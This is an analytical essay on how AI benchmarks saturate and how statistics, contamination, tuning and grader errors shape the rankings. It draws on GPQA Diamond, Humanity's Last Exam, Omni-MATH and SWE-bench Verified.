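They conclude that the order of the benchmarks is stable and that most label changes are to a neighboring label. The correlations support the claim about order, so the index is reasonable for ranking benchmarks by how saturated they are. The labels are much less reliable. With the full sample size, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks keep their labels, and three of the five worked examples move by more than one step. Any count of saturated benchmarks therefore depends heavily on the choice of sample size.

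### Two thresholds in one paper

The paper also includes a conventional statistical test, which treats the first and fifth systems as indistinguishable if R is at most 1.96. When R is 1.96, the index is e^(−3.84), or about 0.02. The "high" label starts at an index of 0.7, where R is 0.60. A benchmark with an index of 0.1 has "low" saturation, even though its first and fifth systems are indistinguishable by the paper's 95 percent criterion.

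Humanity's Last Exam falls into this gap. Its top five systems spanned 11.4 points, and the paper says it retains strong discriminative power, but its R of 1.23 fails the 95 percent test. The paper's description is right. R is low because it is calculated using the square root of the number of questions as the sample size, and it rises to 8.70 when all 2,500 questions are counted. For TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the paper says the 6.7-point range exceeds the uncertainty, but the standard error in its own table is 8.6 points.

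Using the full sample size wouldn't fix the labels by itself. If five equally good systems made independent errors, the first would typically score about 1.6 standard errors above the fifth by chance. With the full sample size, that gives an index of about 0.07, so a tie in ability would usually be labeled "low" saturation. Math-500's value of 0.14 is what one would expect from five systems of about equal ability, so the recalculation changes its label but not the conclusion that it can't separate them.

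The formula for the standard error could also be more precise. It assumes the systems answered different questions, but they answered the same questions and tend to miss the same ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends a paired comparison, which uses the difference between two systems' scores on each question.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how large a gap between two systems must be to be statistically significant on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two systems that each solve about half the problems, the gap must be 11 points under the unpaired formula, about 8 with a paired comparison, and between 2 and 4 if researchers also average several attempts at each problem. A five-point gap could therefore be significant or not, depending on how researchers ran and analysed the benchmark.

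Pairing the results by question wouldn't be enough to show a significant difference between the first and fifth systems on Math-500. In the most favorable case, the fifth system missed the same four questions as the first, plus five more. A sign test on those five questions gives a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Averaging each system's results over repeated attempts might help more, because Wang found that most of the noise in a comparison on this benchmark came from systems giving different answers on different attempts.

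### Saturated for which systems?

Saturation also depends on which systems are compared. *SimGuide* (2026) used the SimBench benchmark to compare ways of giving an AI agent information about its user. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the benchmark detected all five of the differences tested. It detected three with GPT-4o and two with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often got perfect scores. A benchmark that can't rank the best systems may still be useful for comparing smaller or cheaper ones.

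The top five systems on a public leaderboard may not be the five best in existence. All five in the Math-500 example date from 2025. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), developers no longer report Math-500 scores for newer models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Saturation is one possible reason, but developers may also omit a benchmark because of its cost or an unflattering score.

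Using a newer set of systems can change the result considerably. The five systems tied for second place on the Humanity's Last Exam leaderboard would on their own have an index of 0.95, compared with 0.22 for the paper's top five. The 0.95 excludes the leader, so it is not the index for the whole leaderboard. The tied systems score around 45 percent, so their tie looks like stagnation.

### When saturation is good news

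If a benchmark fairly tests a clearly defined skill, saturation can mean that the best systems have mastered it. Suppose a test samples the whole range of three-digit additions, and five systems each answer 99.9 percent correctly. A harder version isn't needed to establish that they can add three-digit numbers. The test remains useful as a basic check on new systems, which is the role Zhu and colleagues suggest for saturated benchmarks.

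A high score is weaker evidence of a skill when the questions cover only part of it. *Dynabench* (2021), which introduced a platform for continually collecting new test questions, observed that models that outscored humans on benchmarks still failed on simple challenge examples. Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation most harmful on benchmarks with known flaws, because it creates false confidence that a question about AI capabilities is settled.

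Even on a sound test, two systems that tie near the ceiling can still differ enough to matter in use. Suppose one system gets 99 percent of questions right and another 99.5 percent. Over a million similar questions, the first would make about 10,000 mistakes and the second about 5,000. On a 500-question test, they would differ by two or three answers, which could easily be chance. Using the unpaired formula and the full sample size, the test would need about 2,300 questions for the expected gap to reach 1.96 standard errors.

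## How benchmarks saturate after release

The saturation index describes a benchmark at one moment, so it doesn't show how long the benchmark took to reach that state or why. To find out, researchers have compared benchmarks of different ages and tracked scores on individual benchmarks over time.

### Sixty benchmarks compared

Akhtar and colleagues applied their index to 60 benchmarks. They started with 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 model reports and similar documents that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, then added two from a search of highly cited papers. They kept only text-based benchmarks with clear grading rules and a reasonably current leaderboard, and required those from the developers' documents to appear in at least five of them. They then added a few benchmarks, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. The final 60 were between 1 and 114 months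 old.

A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, including its age, size, languages, answer format and authorship. A second person reviewed each entry, but some errors remained. For example, the entry for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, lists 564 questions instead of 198.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the paper labels high or very high saturation, and 14 of these had an index of at least 0.9. The share at or above 0.7 rose with age, from 42.9 percent of benchmarks less than two years old to 54.5 percent of those more than five years old, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. These percentages would fit 9 of 21 and 12 of 22, for example. With groups of that size, the difference of about 12 points has a standard error of about 15.

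The index does not account for the ceiling, so the 29 benchmarks include some that are only stagnant, such as LiveBench. If many of the stagnant ones are new, they could hide an effect of benchmark age.

### What might protect a benchmark

Akhtar and colleagues also tested several common beliefs about which benchmarks last.

| Property | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | By number of citations | Weak link after allowing for age (correlation 0.22, p = 0.12) |
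| Hidden test set | 4 hidden, 56 public | No clear difference |
| Answer format | 28 closed, 31 open-ended | No clear difference |
| Language | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only more saturated, but 16 months older on average |
| Templates | 14 templated, 46 not | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |
| Authorship | Expert, crowdsourced or synthetic | Expert-written less saturated at similar ages |
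| Size | By number of questions | Larger tests less saturated |

In their conference slides, Akhtar and colleagues call it a myth that hidden test sets prevent saturation, but four benchmarks with hidden test sets are too few to establish this. Even if none of the four had been saturated, the result would have missed the usual 5 percent cutoff for statistical significance. Since 31 of the 60 benchmarks were unsaturated, four picked at random would all be unsaturated about 6 percent of the time. Nobody knows yet whether hiding the questions helps.

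The comparison of answer formats is better, because the two groups are similar in size and age. It suggests that switching from multiple choice to free-form answers doesn't prevent saturation. But with about 30 benchmarks in each group, a difference of 20 percentage points in the share saturated could easily go undetected. The result for popularity is also inconclusive, since the data are compatible with anything from no correlation with saturation to one of about 0.45.

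The finding about test size follows partly from the index's formula. If the best system scores 90 percent and the fifth-best scores 87, the index is 0.91 (very high saturation) on a test of 500 questions but 0.67 (moderate saturation) on a test of 8,000. The finding is therefore weak evidence about how systems' scores change over time.

A regression that included all these properties accounted for 88 percent of the variation in the index, and age and size had the most consistent effects. That is a very close fit for 60 benchmarks and at least nine predictors, one of which is part of the formula for the index. The regression appears to have been tested on the same 60 benchmarks used to fit it, both for this figure and for its reported success at separating saturated from unsaturated benchmarks, so it might do much worse on new ones.

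### Expert authorship and the date of the snapshot

Expert authorship was the only design choice that Akhtar and colleagues found to protect against saturation. However, the crowdsourced benchmarks in the sample were older on average than the expert-written ones, and comparing only benchmarks of similar age leaves few in each group. Some expert-written benchmarks had also saturated, including Math-500, with an index of 0.92. The scores listed for GPQA Diamond, also written by experts, give an index of 0.80, or 0.88 with the correct number of questions.

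Akhtar and colleagues gave ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as one example of a benchmark that had not saturated despite long exposure, but it has since saturated too. In September 2026, OpenAI's announcement of its new model, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed five systems' scores on the first version of the test, all between 97.5 and 98.5 percent.

Several of Akhtar and colleagues' hypotheses were about speed, for example that public benchmarks saturate faster than hidden ones. A snapshot can't measure speed, because a five-year-old benchmark that is saturated today may have saturated four years ago or four weeks ago. They acknowledge that they need data over time.

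Leaderboards also go out of date. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, several recent model reports leave out MMLU and Math-500. Once developers stop reporting a benchmark, its five best listed systems stay the same, so the index does too.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing the questions regularly, and cite Dynabench and BIG-Bench as benchmarks that resist saturation, though neither is among the 60 benchmarks. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, which add new questions, had saturation indices of 0.99 and 0.77. New questions make leaks less likely, but they don't separate the best systems unless they are hard enough.

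### Three common progress curves

An older survey does use data over time. Ott and colleagues collected results on 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from Papers With Code, a public archive of benchmark scores. Only about half had results from three or more points in time. For each benchmark they traced the best score so far, and they grouped the curves by shape with a clustering algorithm. To qualify, a curve needed at least five record-setting results over at least a year, which left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks. (A benchmark can have several curves because some report more than one measure.)

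| Shape of the curve | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then a plateau | 378 | 35% |
| Long plateau, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22% |

In the last group, which makes up more than a fifth of the curves, scores were nearly flat for a long time before they jumped, so a plateau does not necessarily mean that progress has ended.

Scores can also plateau before reaching a ceiling, because methods stopped improving or because researchers lost interest and stopped submitting results. The shape of a curve doesn't show which cause applies, so Ott and colleagues label the group "saturation/stagnation." From a sample of 365 papers, they estimated that the archive held only about a third of the record-setting results, so some apparent jumps may reflect missing data. The survey also predates most of the systems discussed here, so its percentages may not apply to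 current benchmarks.

### Why steady progress makes an S-shaped curve

The curves look less different once one considers how a score depends on ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using 1,324 scores. They gave each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and chose the values that best fit the formula

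$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

When a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50 percent. The score is close to zero far below that point and close to 100 percent far above it. The slope, α, depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, α is large and scores rise quickly once models reach that level. Mixing easy and hard questions makes α smaller and the rise more gradual.

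The researchers found that the ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Suppose that rate holds and a benchmark has a slope of 4 (a value chosen for illustration). Ability then rises by 0.275 units every six months, but the score does this:

| Time from the halfway point | Score | Gain over six months |
|---|---|---|
| −2 years | 1% | |
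| −1.5 years | 4% | 2 points |
| −1 year | 10% | 6 points |
| −6 months | 25% | 15 points |
| 0 | 50% | 25 points |
| +6 months | 75% | 25 points |
| +1 year | 90% | 15 points |
| +1.5 years | 96% | 6 points |
| +2 years | 99% | 2 points |

Someone who watched only this benchmark would see a year of slow progress, a sudden breakthrough and then a slowdown, even though the systems' ability rose at the same rate throughout. In Ott and colleagues' survey, the long plateau followed by a sudden rise could be the lower half of such a curve, and the early rise followed by a plateau could be the upper half. Some of the plateaus and rises in the survey surely had other causes.

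The formula also explains why the best systems become hard to tell apart. If two systems differ slightly in ability, by Δ, and score around s, their scores differ by about

$$\alpha\,\Delta\,s(1-s)$$

With a slope of 4, two systems that differ by 0.1 units score 10 points apart when their scores are around 50 percent and 1.2 points apart when they are around 97 percent. The standard error also shrinks near the ceiling, but more slowly, because it depends on the square root of s(1 − s), where s is the score as a fraction. Separating the same two systems therefore takes about 8.6 times as many questions at 97 percent as at 50 percent. In late 2025, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, so gaps of 0.1 units were typical.

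The model is a simplification. Ho and colleagues point out that faulty questions can keep the highest achievable score below 100 percent, and that guessing gives an expected score of 25 percent on a four-option test. They also note that new benchmarks may look harder than they are, because nearly all the available scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. A single number for ability also can't capture specialization. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

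Whether ability rose "steadily" also depends on the scale, because a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. One reason to take the scale seriously is that it agrees with a measure that isn't a benchmark score, the time a person would need for tasks the model can complete. For models with both measurements, estimated ability accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of that time.

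### GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond has gone through most of this curve in under three years. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes how the benchmark's 198 four-option questions were chosen from a set of 448 in biology, physics and chemistry. A question qualified only if two experts in the field answered it correctly and most skilled non-experts got it wrong. On the full set, experts were right 65 percent of the time and non-experts 34 percent, even though the non-experts had web access and spent over half an hour on each question.

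The table shows the best score at release, in Akhtar and colleagues' data and in OpenAI's announcement, which The Next Web (2026) covered on September 4. The last column rescales the scores so that guessing scores zero.

| Date | Best score | Share of the range above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 38.8% (GPT-4) | 18% |
| Late 2025 | 87.7% (Grok 4) | 84% |
| September 2026 | 96.0% (GPT-6 Astra) | 95% |

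Progress slowed from about 24 points a year in the first period to about 10 in the second, but it hardly slowed in log odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), where x is the share in the last column. The S-shaped curve suggests this measure because, for a fixed benchmark, log odds rise in proportion to ability. They rose by about 1.6 a year and then 1.5. The close match is partly luck, because the date of the middle score is approximate, and getting two more questions right or wrong in 2026 would have changed the second rate to about 1.8 or 1.2. But the smaller gains in points are not evidence that the systems were improving more slowly.

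By September 2026 the benchmark was saturated. OpenAI's table lists six systems, and the best five scored between 93.7 and 96.0 percent. That gap of 2.3 points is between four and five questions, or about one standard error even with the full sample size. The saturation index is 0.93. *Sanity Checks*, published that May, still called the set a meaningful discriminator for the best systems. By September it no longer meaningfully separated them, though it can still separate weaker ones.

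Even in the late-2025 data, the first and fifth systems were only about 1.4 standard errors apart. A test of 198 questions loses the ability to rank close competitors long before they can answer every question correctly.

Evaluators have begun to drop GPQA. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into an index. The index still included GPQA when Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June. GPQA is not among the nine components of the later version described in the company's *GPT-6 Astra*.

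Refusals can also change a score substantially. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes a test of Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond by another evaluator, Vals AI. The model scored 93.18 percent when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions that Fable 5's safeguards had blocked, and 55.56 percent when the blocked questions counted as wrong. On a chart, the lower score would look like a large loss of scientific knowledge, even though the safeguards caused the drop.

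### Humanity's Last Exam

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam started much lower because its organisers selected questions that systems at the time failed. Phan and colleagues logged over 70,000 attempts to write a suitable question. The models used for screening failed about 13,000 questions, which human reviewers then narrowed down further.

Selecting questions that the screening models answered wrongly lowers those models' scores in particular. Some questions got through because a model happened to make a mistake that it wouldn't repeat, and others because they exposed a weakness that a different model might not share. A new model can therefore score several points higher without being more capable overall. Phan and colleagues caution that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

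Later scores are comparable only if the systems worked under the same conditions. The most important condition is whether they could use tools, such as web search or a program for running code. About 14 percent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam include an image, so some developers report results only on the text questions. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* says that people often mix up scores from the full and text-only sets, and that Scale AI's own leaderboard focuses on systems without tools.

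| Date | System | Score | Tools | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7% | No | All |
| Early 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | No | All |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini | 13.4% | No | Text only |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | No | All |
| Late 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46.1% | No | All |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | Yes | Not specified |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.0% | Yes | Not specified |
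| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | Yes | Not specified |

The scores with tools come from OpenAI's table and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Sonnet 5.5 wasn't the best system without tools at the time, so the record without tools was higher than its score.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reported that all scores were still below 30 percent in September 2025, apparently leaving out systems with tools. By February 12, 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had set a record of 48.4 percent, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). Phan and colleagues had written at release, when the best systems scored around 10 percent, that systems could plausibly pass 50 percent by the end of 2025. By this count their forecast was a few months too optimistic, but still good given how low the scores were when they made it.

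In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 53 percent in Artificial Analysis' tests, although it refused 9 percent of the questions. Artificial Analysis now lists it at 55.5 percent, with Claude Opus 4.8 answering in its place where necessary. OpenAI's table lists the same model at 63.8 percent with tools. The difference of about eight points roughly indicates how much tools help, but the two testers may have used different questions, judges and settings.

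Plotting all these figures as one series would exaggerate the recent rise. Scores rose 66 points from o1's 8.0 percent to Fable 5.2's 74.2 percent, but part of the gain comes from allowing tools. Changes to the questions also affect scores. *HLE-Verified* (2026) revised faulty questions and answers, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 24.9 percent on the original exam and 36.4 percent on the revised one. Artificial Analysis has switched to a subset called HLE-Diamond, whose scores don't belong in the series either.

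Humanity's Last Exam is not saturated. In Anthropic's table, the system closest to Fable 5.2 scored 67.7 percent, a gap of 6.5 points. If both scores cover all 2,500 questions, that gap is about five standard errors. The best scores are now in the steep part of the curve of score against ability, or just beyond it, so if ability keeps rising at the same rate, scores should soon start to rise more slowly.

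### Better systems, leaked questions and tuning

Scores on a static benchmark can rise because systems have become more capable, because they have seen the questions before, or because developers have tuned them to the test. Akhtar and colleagues attribute the effect of a benchmark's age mainly to repeated exposure, though they say their data can't identify the cause. The effect fits all three explanations equally well, since systems have also had more time to improve since an older benchmark's release.

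Leaks, usually called contamination, happen when test questions end up in a system's training data. Public benchmarks and their answers are on the web, and developers train their systems on web text. Akhtar and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Balloccu and colleagues, which found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. They also cite work by Deng and colleagues, which found that GPT-4 could fill in missing parts of test questions suspiciously well. Exposure makes high scores on public tests less trustworthy, though it doesn't prove that a system memorized the answers or show how many points it gained. A system with web search may also find a published answer during the test itself.

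The best way to detect contamination is to write new questions of the same kind. OpenAI did this for ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Concerned that models had already encountered the older vulnerabilities, OpenAI built a second version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months.

| | ExploitBench | New vulnerabilities |
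|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

Astra completely saturated the original version but had plenty of room to improve on the new one. Contamination may explain some of the drop in its score, but the new vulnerabilities could also be harder to exploit, and these figures don't show how much each contributed. Testing human experts on both versions would help, because a similar drop in their scores would suggest that the new version is harder. Astra also led Sol on the new version, so its advantage didn't come only from having seen the old one.

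Developers can tune a model to a benchmark without a leak by training on similar questions, adjusting prompts, or keeping the version that does best on a popular test. A mild form of tuning can occur in reporting, as when OpenAI's table gives each model's highest score at any effort setting, which slightly favors lucky results. Tuning can also produce a real but narrow improvement, as when a developer trains heavily on code and the model gets better at most coding tasks. Ho and colleagues may have detected this in the Claude and Gemini models. Such tuning is a problem only if readers take the score as evidence of something broader, or if the training fits one benchmark's quirks, as OpenAI suspected with the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

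Scores on both GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam have probably risen mainly because systems have improved. Scores have also risen on many other benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues could account for most of the variation with a single measure of ability. That would be surprising if the gains came from leaks of particular tests. Widespread contamination could still raise scores on many public benchmarks together, so problems without a published answer provide stronger evidence. GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The best earlier bound was 240, so no training set contained that proof.

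Humanity's Last Exam allows a more direct check because Phan and colleagues kept a private set of questions to detect overfitting. If a system scores 74 percent on the public questions and about the same on the private ones, contamination can't have contributed much. If it scores 60 percent on the private ones, the public score is misleading. The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard, which the organisers could test with models trained before the exam came out.

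When scores are near the ceiling, even a few leaked answers can change the ranking. The six systems in OpenAI's table span 3.4 points on GPQA Diamond, or about seven questions. Memorizing seven answers could move a system from last place to first, though it would explain very little of the rise from 38.8 to 96.0 percent.

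## How grading errors produce or hide saturation

Suppose two systems with true accuracies of 97 and 99 percent each answer 1,000 questions. A perfect grader would separate them easily, because the gap is about 3.2 standard errors. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 would, by the earlier formula, report scores of 92.3 and 94.1 percent. These errors shrink the gap to about 1.6 standard errors, too small to be statistically significant, even though the questions can still separate the two systems.

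| Out of 1,000 answers | System at 97% | System at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers the judge rejects | 28.5 | 9.5 |
| Correct answers the judge rejects | 48.5 | 49.5 |
| Total marked wrong | 77 | 59 |

The weaker system makes three times as many real mistakes, but the judge adds about 49 false rejections to each system's total. These make up five sixths of the stronger system's apparent failures. Even a perfect system would score only 95 percent with this judge. The test would need about 4,000 questions to separate the two systems as clearly as a perfect grader could with 1,000.

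A lenient judge can make a test look nearly saturated when it isn't. Suppose two systems have true accuracies of 80 and 90 percent. A judge that accepts every correct answer and 60 percent of the wrong ones would score them at 92 and 96 percent, even though the weaker system gets one question in five wrong. With 1,000 questions, the scores still distinguish the systems, because the gap is 3.8 standard errors, compared with 6.3 under a perfect grader. With 200 questions, the lenient judge shrinks the gap from 2.8 standard errors to 1.7, which is too small to distinguish them reliably, so the test appears saturated.

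A strict judge can hide saturation. If it rejects 30 percent of correct answers, systems that answer every question correctly will score only 70 percent, and progress will seem to have stalled.

### Omni-MATH under two judges

Ballon and colleagues' audit of Omni-MATH, the source of the olympiad sum discussed earlier, shows what a change of judge can do to a real leaderboard. The benchmark has 4,428 competition problems. A mathematician went through all the problem statements twice, and Ballon and colleagues edited 647 of them, for example to restore missing information. They tagged 247 as unsuitable for grading against a short reference answer. Of these, 115 ask for a proof, 61 involve an image, 54 ask for an estimate and 25 are duplicates, empty or otherwise unusable. (A few problems have more than one tag.)

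Five systems answered the remaining 4,181 problems. Two judges graded the answers: Omni-Judge, a small open model released with the benchmark, and GPT-5 mini, which used a version of the prompt from Humanity's Last Exam.

| System | Score from GPT-5 mini | Score from Omni-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% | 83.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 83.0% | 77.5% |
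| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 74.9% |

Gemini leads Kimi by 3.1 points when GPT-5 mini is the judge, but trails it by 3.6 when Omni-Judge is. Both gaps are more than four standard errors, so either leaderboard would appear to have a clear winner. Switching from GPT-5 mini to Omni-Judge also erases Gemini's 5.4-point lead over GPT-5, leaving the two tied.

Much of the difference comes from the hardest problems. On the easiest of four difficulty tiers, Omni-Judge scored every system 1.5 to 3.3 points lower than GPT-5 mini did. On the hardest tier, it scored Gemini 12.0 points lower and Kimi 3.9 points higher.

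This benchmark wasn't saturated under either judge, despite the paper's title, *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*. The five systems span 10.6 points with GPT-5 mini and 12.1 with Omni-Judge, and Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index is about 0.06 and 0.04, respectively. Omni-Judge separated most of the systems, though probably in the wrong order, so the conclusion that it can't differentiate them is too strong.

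### Which judge was wrong

The two judges scored GPT-5 only 1.1 points apart but disagreed on 338 of its answers. Judging from the scores, GPT-5 mini alone accepted about 191 of these answers and Omni-Judge alone accepted about 147, so most of the disagreements cancelled out in the total.

Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 cases. The dataset was at fault in 14 of them, with 11 wrong or incomplete reference answers and 3 badly posed problems. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4 percent of the rest, usually because it misjudged whether two answers were equivalent. For example, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 as the height of a cone because the reference answer was written as 1/2 + √93/6.

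Omni-Judge's 96.4 percent error rate covers only the answers where the judges disagreed, which were 8 percent of GPT-5's answers. If the sample was representative, those errors affected between 6 and 7 percent of all GPT-5's answers. Any errors that both judges made would add to that.

The mathematicians checked only GPT-5's answers, so the audit can't directly show whether Gemini or Kimi deserved first place. Its results make GPT-5 mini's ranking more believable, but checking a sample of disagreements on Gemini's and Kimi's answers would have been a better test.

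One faulty reference led the more careful of two judges to reject a correct answer that the other accepted. The problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference lists only four pairs, the largest being (3, 1) and its reverse. GPT-5 gave an infinite family, which includes (9, 2): 9 × 2 − 1 is 17, and 81 + 4 is 85, or five times 17. GPT-5 mini followed its instructions and rejected this answer because it differed from the reference. Omni-Judge accepted it because GPT-5's solutions included the four listed pairs. Of the roughly 12 errors that the mathematicians attributed to GPT-5 mini, 9 came from faults in the dataset, so a better judge would have avoided few of them.

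### What the check at release found

Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) had validated both of *Omni-MATH*'s judges against graduate students' grades on 100 solutions. GPT-4o, the main judge at the time, agreed with the students on 98 of them. Omni-Judge, a cheaper substitute that Gao and colleagues had trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, agreed on 86. On a larger test set, Omni-Judge agreed with GPT-4o 91 percent of the time and ranked the systems in the same order.

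The validation had already found Omni-Judge wrong on about one answer in seven. Those errors had little effect on the top of the 2024 ranking, where o1-mini scored 60.5 percent, o1-preview 52.6 and the best of the other models about 36. In the 2026 scores from GPT-5 mini, neighboring systems are only 1.6 to 3.7 points apart. Errors like Omni-Judge's matter more when the gaps are this small, though there is no sign that Omni-Judge itself became less accurate overall.

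Omni-Judge's reliability also varied between systems in the 2024 results, which makes close rankings less trustworthy. It agreed with GPT-4o on 96 percent of the solutions by Mathstral, a small mathematics model, but on only 82 percent of those by Llama 3.1 70B.

The two audits also used different standards. The students checked whether each solution matched the reference answer, whereas the mathematicians in 2026 checked whether it was mathematically correct. GPT-4o's 98 percent is good evidence that it could compare answers, but the students' check couldn't reveal a wrong reference answer.

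### Marked wrong for asking for the picture

One of the tagged problems is to find the perimeter of "the figure shown" when x = 3, but the dataset doesn't include the figure. GPT-5 responded with a request for the figure, and Omni-Judge marked the response wrong because it didn't match the reference answer, 23.

GPT-5 responded this way to 28 of the 61 image problems, and Ballon and colleagues confirmed that the text of those 28 didn't contain enough information to solve them. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 responses wrong and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong, so comparing the two judges' verdicts would not have revealed the problem. Both judges were doing their task, which was to compare each response with the reference. But under this grading, a system gets no credit for noticing that a question is impossible, and a lucky guess would be marked correct.

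Estimation problems cause a similar difficulty. One asks how many integers up to a million have a certain property, and the contest gave partial credit for close answers. GPT-5's estimate of 143,498 would have earned 18.44 of 25 points in the contest, but the judge gave it none because the exact count is 130,348.

If no system ever got credit for the 247 tagged problems, the highest possible score on the original benchmark would be 94.4 percent. In practice, systems get some of them right. One of these problems is to find the smallest positive integer that appears in no problem statement at a particular 2023 competition, which a system shouldn't be able to do without the competition papers. GPT-5 had no access to the papers but gave the correct answer, 22, which Ballon and colleagues regard as a possible sign of leaked data.

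### Does the judge have to be smarter?

On any benchmark where a judge grades free-form answers, a correct answer earns credit only if the judge recognizes it as correct.

The next premise is that answers to harder problems are harder to compare with the reference. The judges' scores differed most on the hardest tier of problems, which supports this. But the scores alone can't show which judge made more errors, and the published audit doesn't break down its results by difficulty.

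Ballon and colleagues also argue that grading becomes the bottleneck as systems approach the ceiling. This follows because false rejections make up a larger share of the answers marked wrong as true accuracy rises. For a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, that share is about 17 percent when a system's true accuracy is 80 percent and 84 percent when it is 99 percent.

The last premise is that a judge must be more capable than the systems it grades. If that is true, scores will stop separating systems once the systems overtake the judge, which could happen at scores well below 100 percent.

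The study's results count against this premise. GPT-5 mini is a smaller, cheaper version of GPT-5, yet it was wrong in only about 3 of the sampled disagreements on GPT-5's answers, excluding dataset errors. It had the reference answer, which also helped the judges in Krumdick and colleagues' study grade questions they had got wrong themselves. A judge needs to recognize equivalent answers well enough that its errors are small compared with the gaps between systems, which GPT-5 mini did and Omni-Judge didn't.

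GPT-5 mini's record may be less impressive than it looks, because the mathematicians didn't examine the 3,843 answers on which the two judges agreed. If both judges were wrong on 1 percent of those, that would add 38 errors, about as many as GPT-5 mini made across all 338 disagreements, judging by the sample. Shared errors are most likely where the reference answer is wrong, because both judges had been told to trust it. Ballon and colleagues say they can't claim GPT-5 mini is always correct. Checking a random sample of the agreements would have shown how far to trust GPT-5 mini.

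A weak judge can therefore distort a benchmark long before the systems master it, but a judge doesn't have to be smarter than the systems to avoid this.

### Programs make these errors too

The HELM leaderboard graded answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with a program that took the last number in each response. On a problem about buying popsicles and ice cream bars, where the correct total is $7, the program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, found that it also treated "3 PM" and "15:00" as different answers.

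They had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 questions, and human inspection found about 30 of them invalid. Of these, about 28 had grading faults, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong reference answer. A grading fault lowers a system's score only when the system writes its answer in a form the grading program can't handle, so not every system necessarily lost 28 points. A system that always writes prices with two decimals could score several points lower than an equally good one that doesn't. On a saturated test, that difference is enough to change the rankings. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from last to second on GSM8K after the benchmark was revised.

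Coding benchmarks grade answers by running the code, so wording doesn't matter, but their tests can still reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a benchmark it had helped create. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on real software bugs. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

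OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4 percent). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which wasn't in the task description, so a working fix with a different function name would fail. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

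If all 82 tasks were impossible, the highest achievable score would be 83.6 percent. The best system, which seemed to have 19 points left to gain, would have had less than three. The impossible tasks would then explain most of the slowdown, which had looked like a limit on the models.

Flawed tests lowered scores, but leaks raised them, so a system could pass the supposed ceiling by recalling details that the tests required. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of published fixes.

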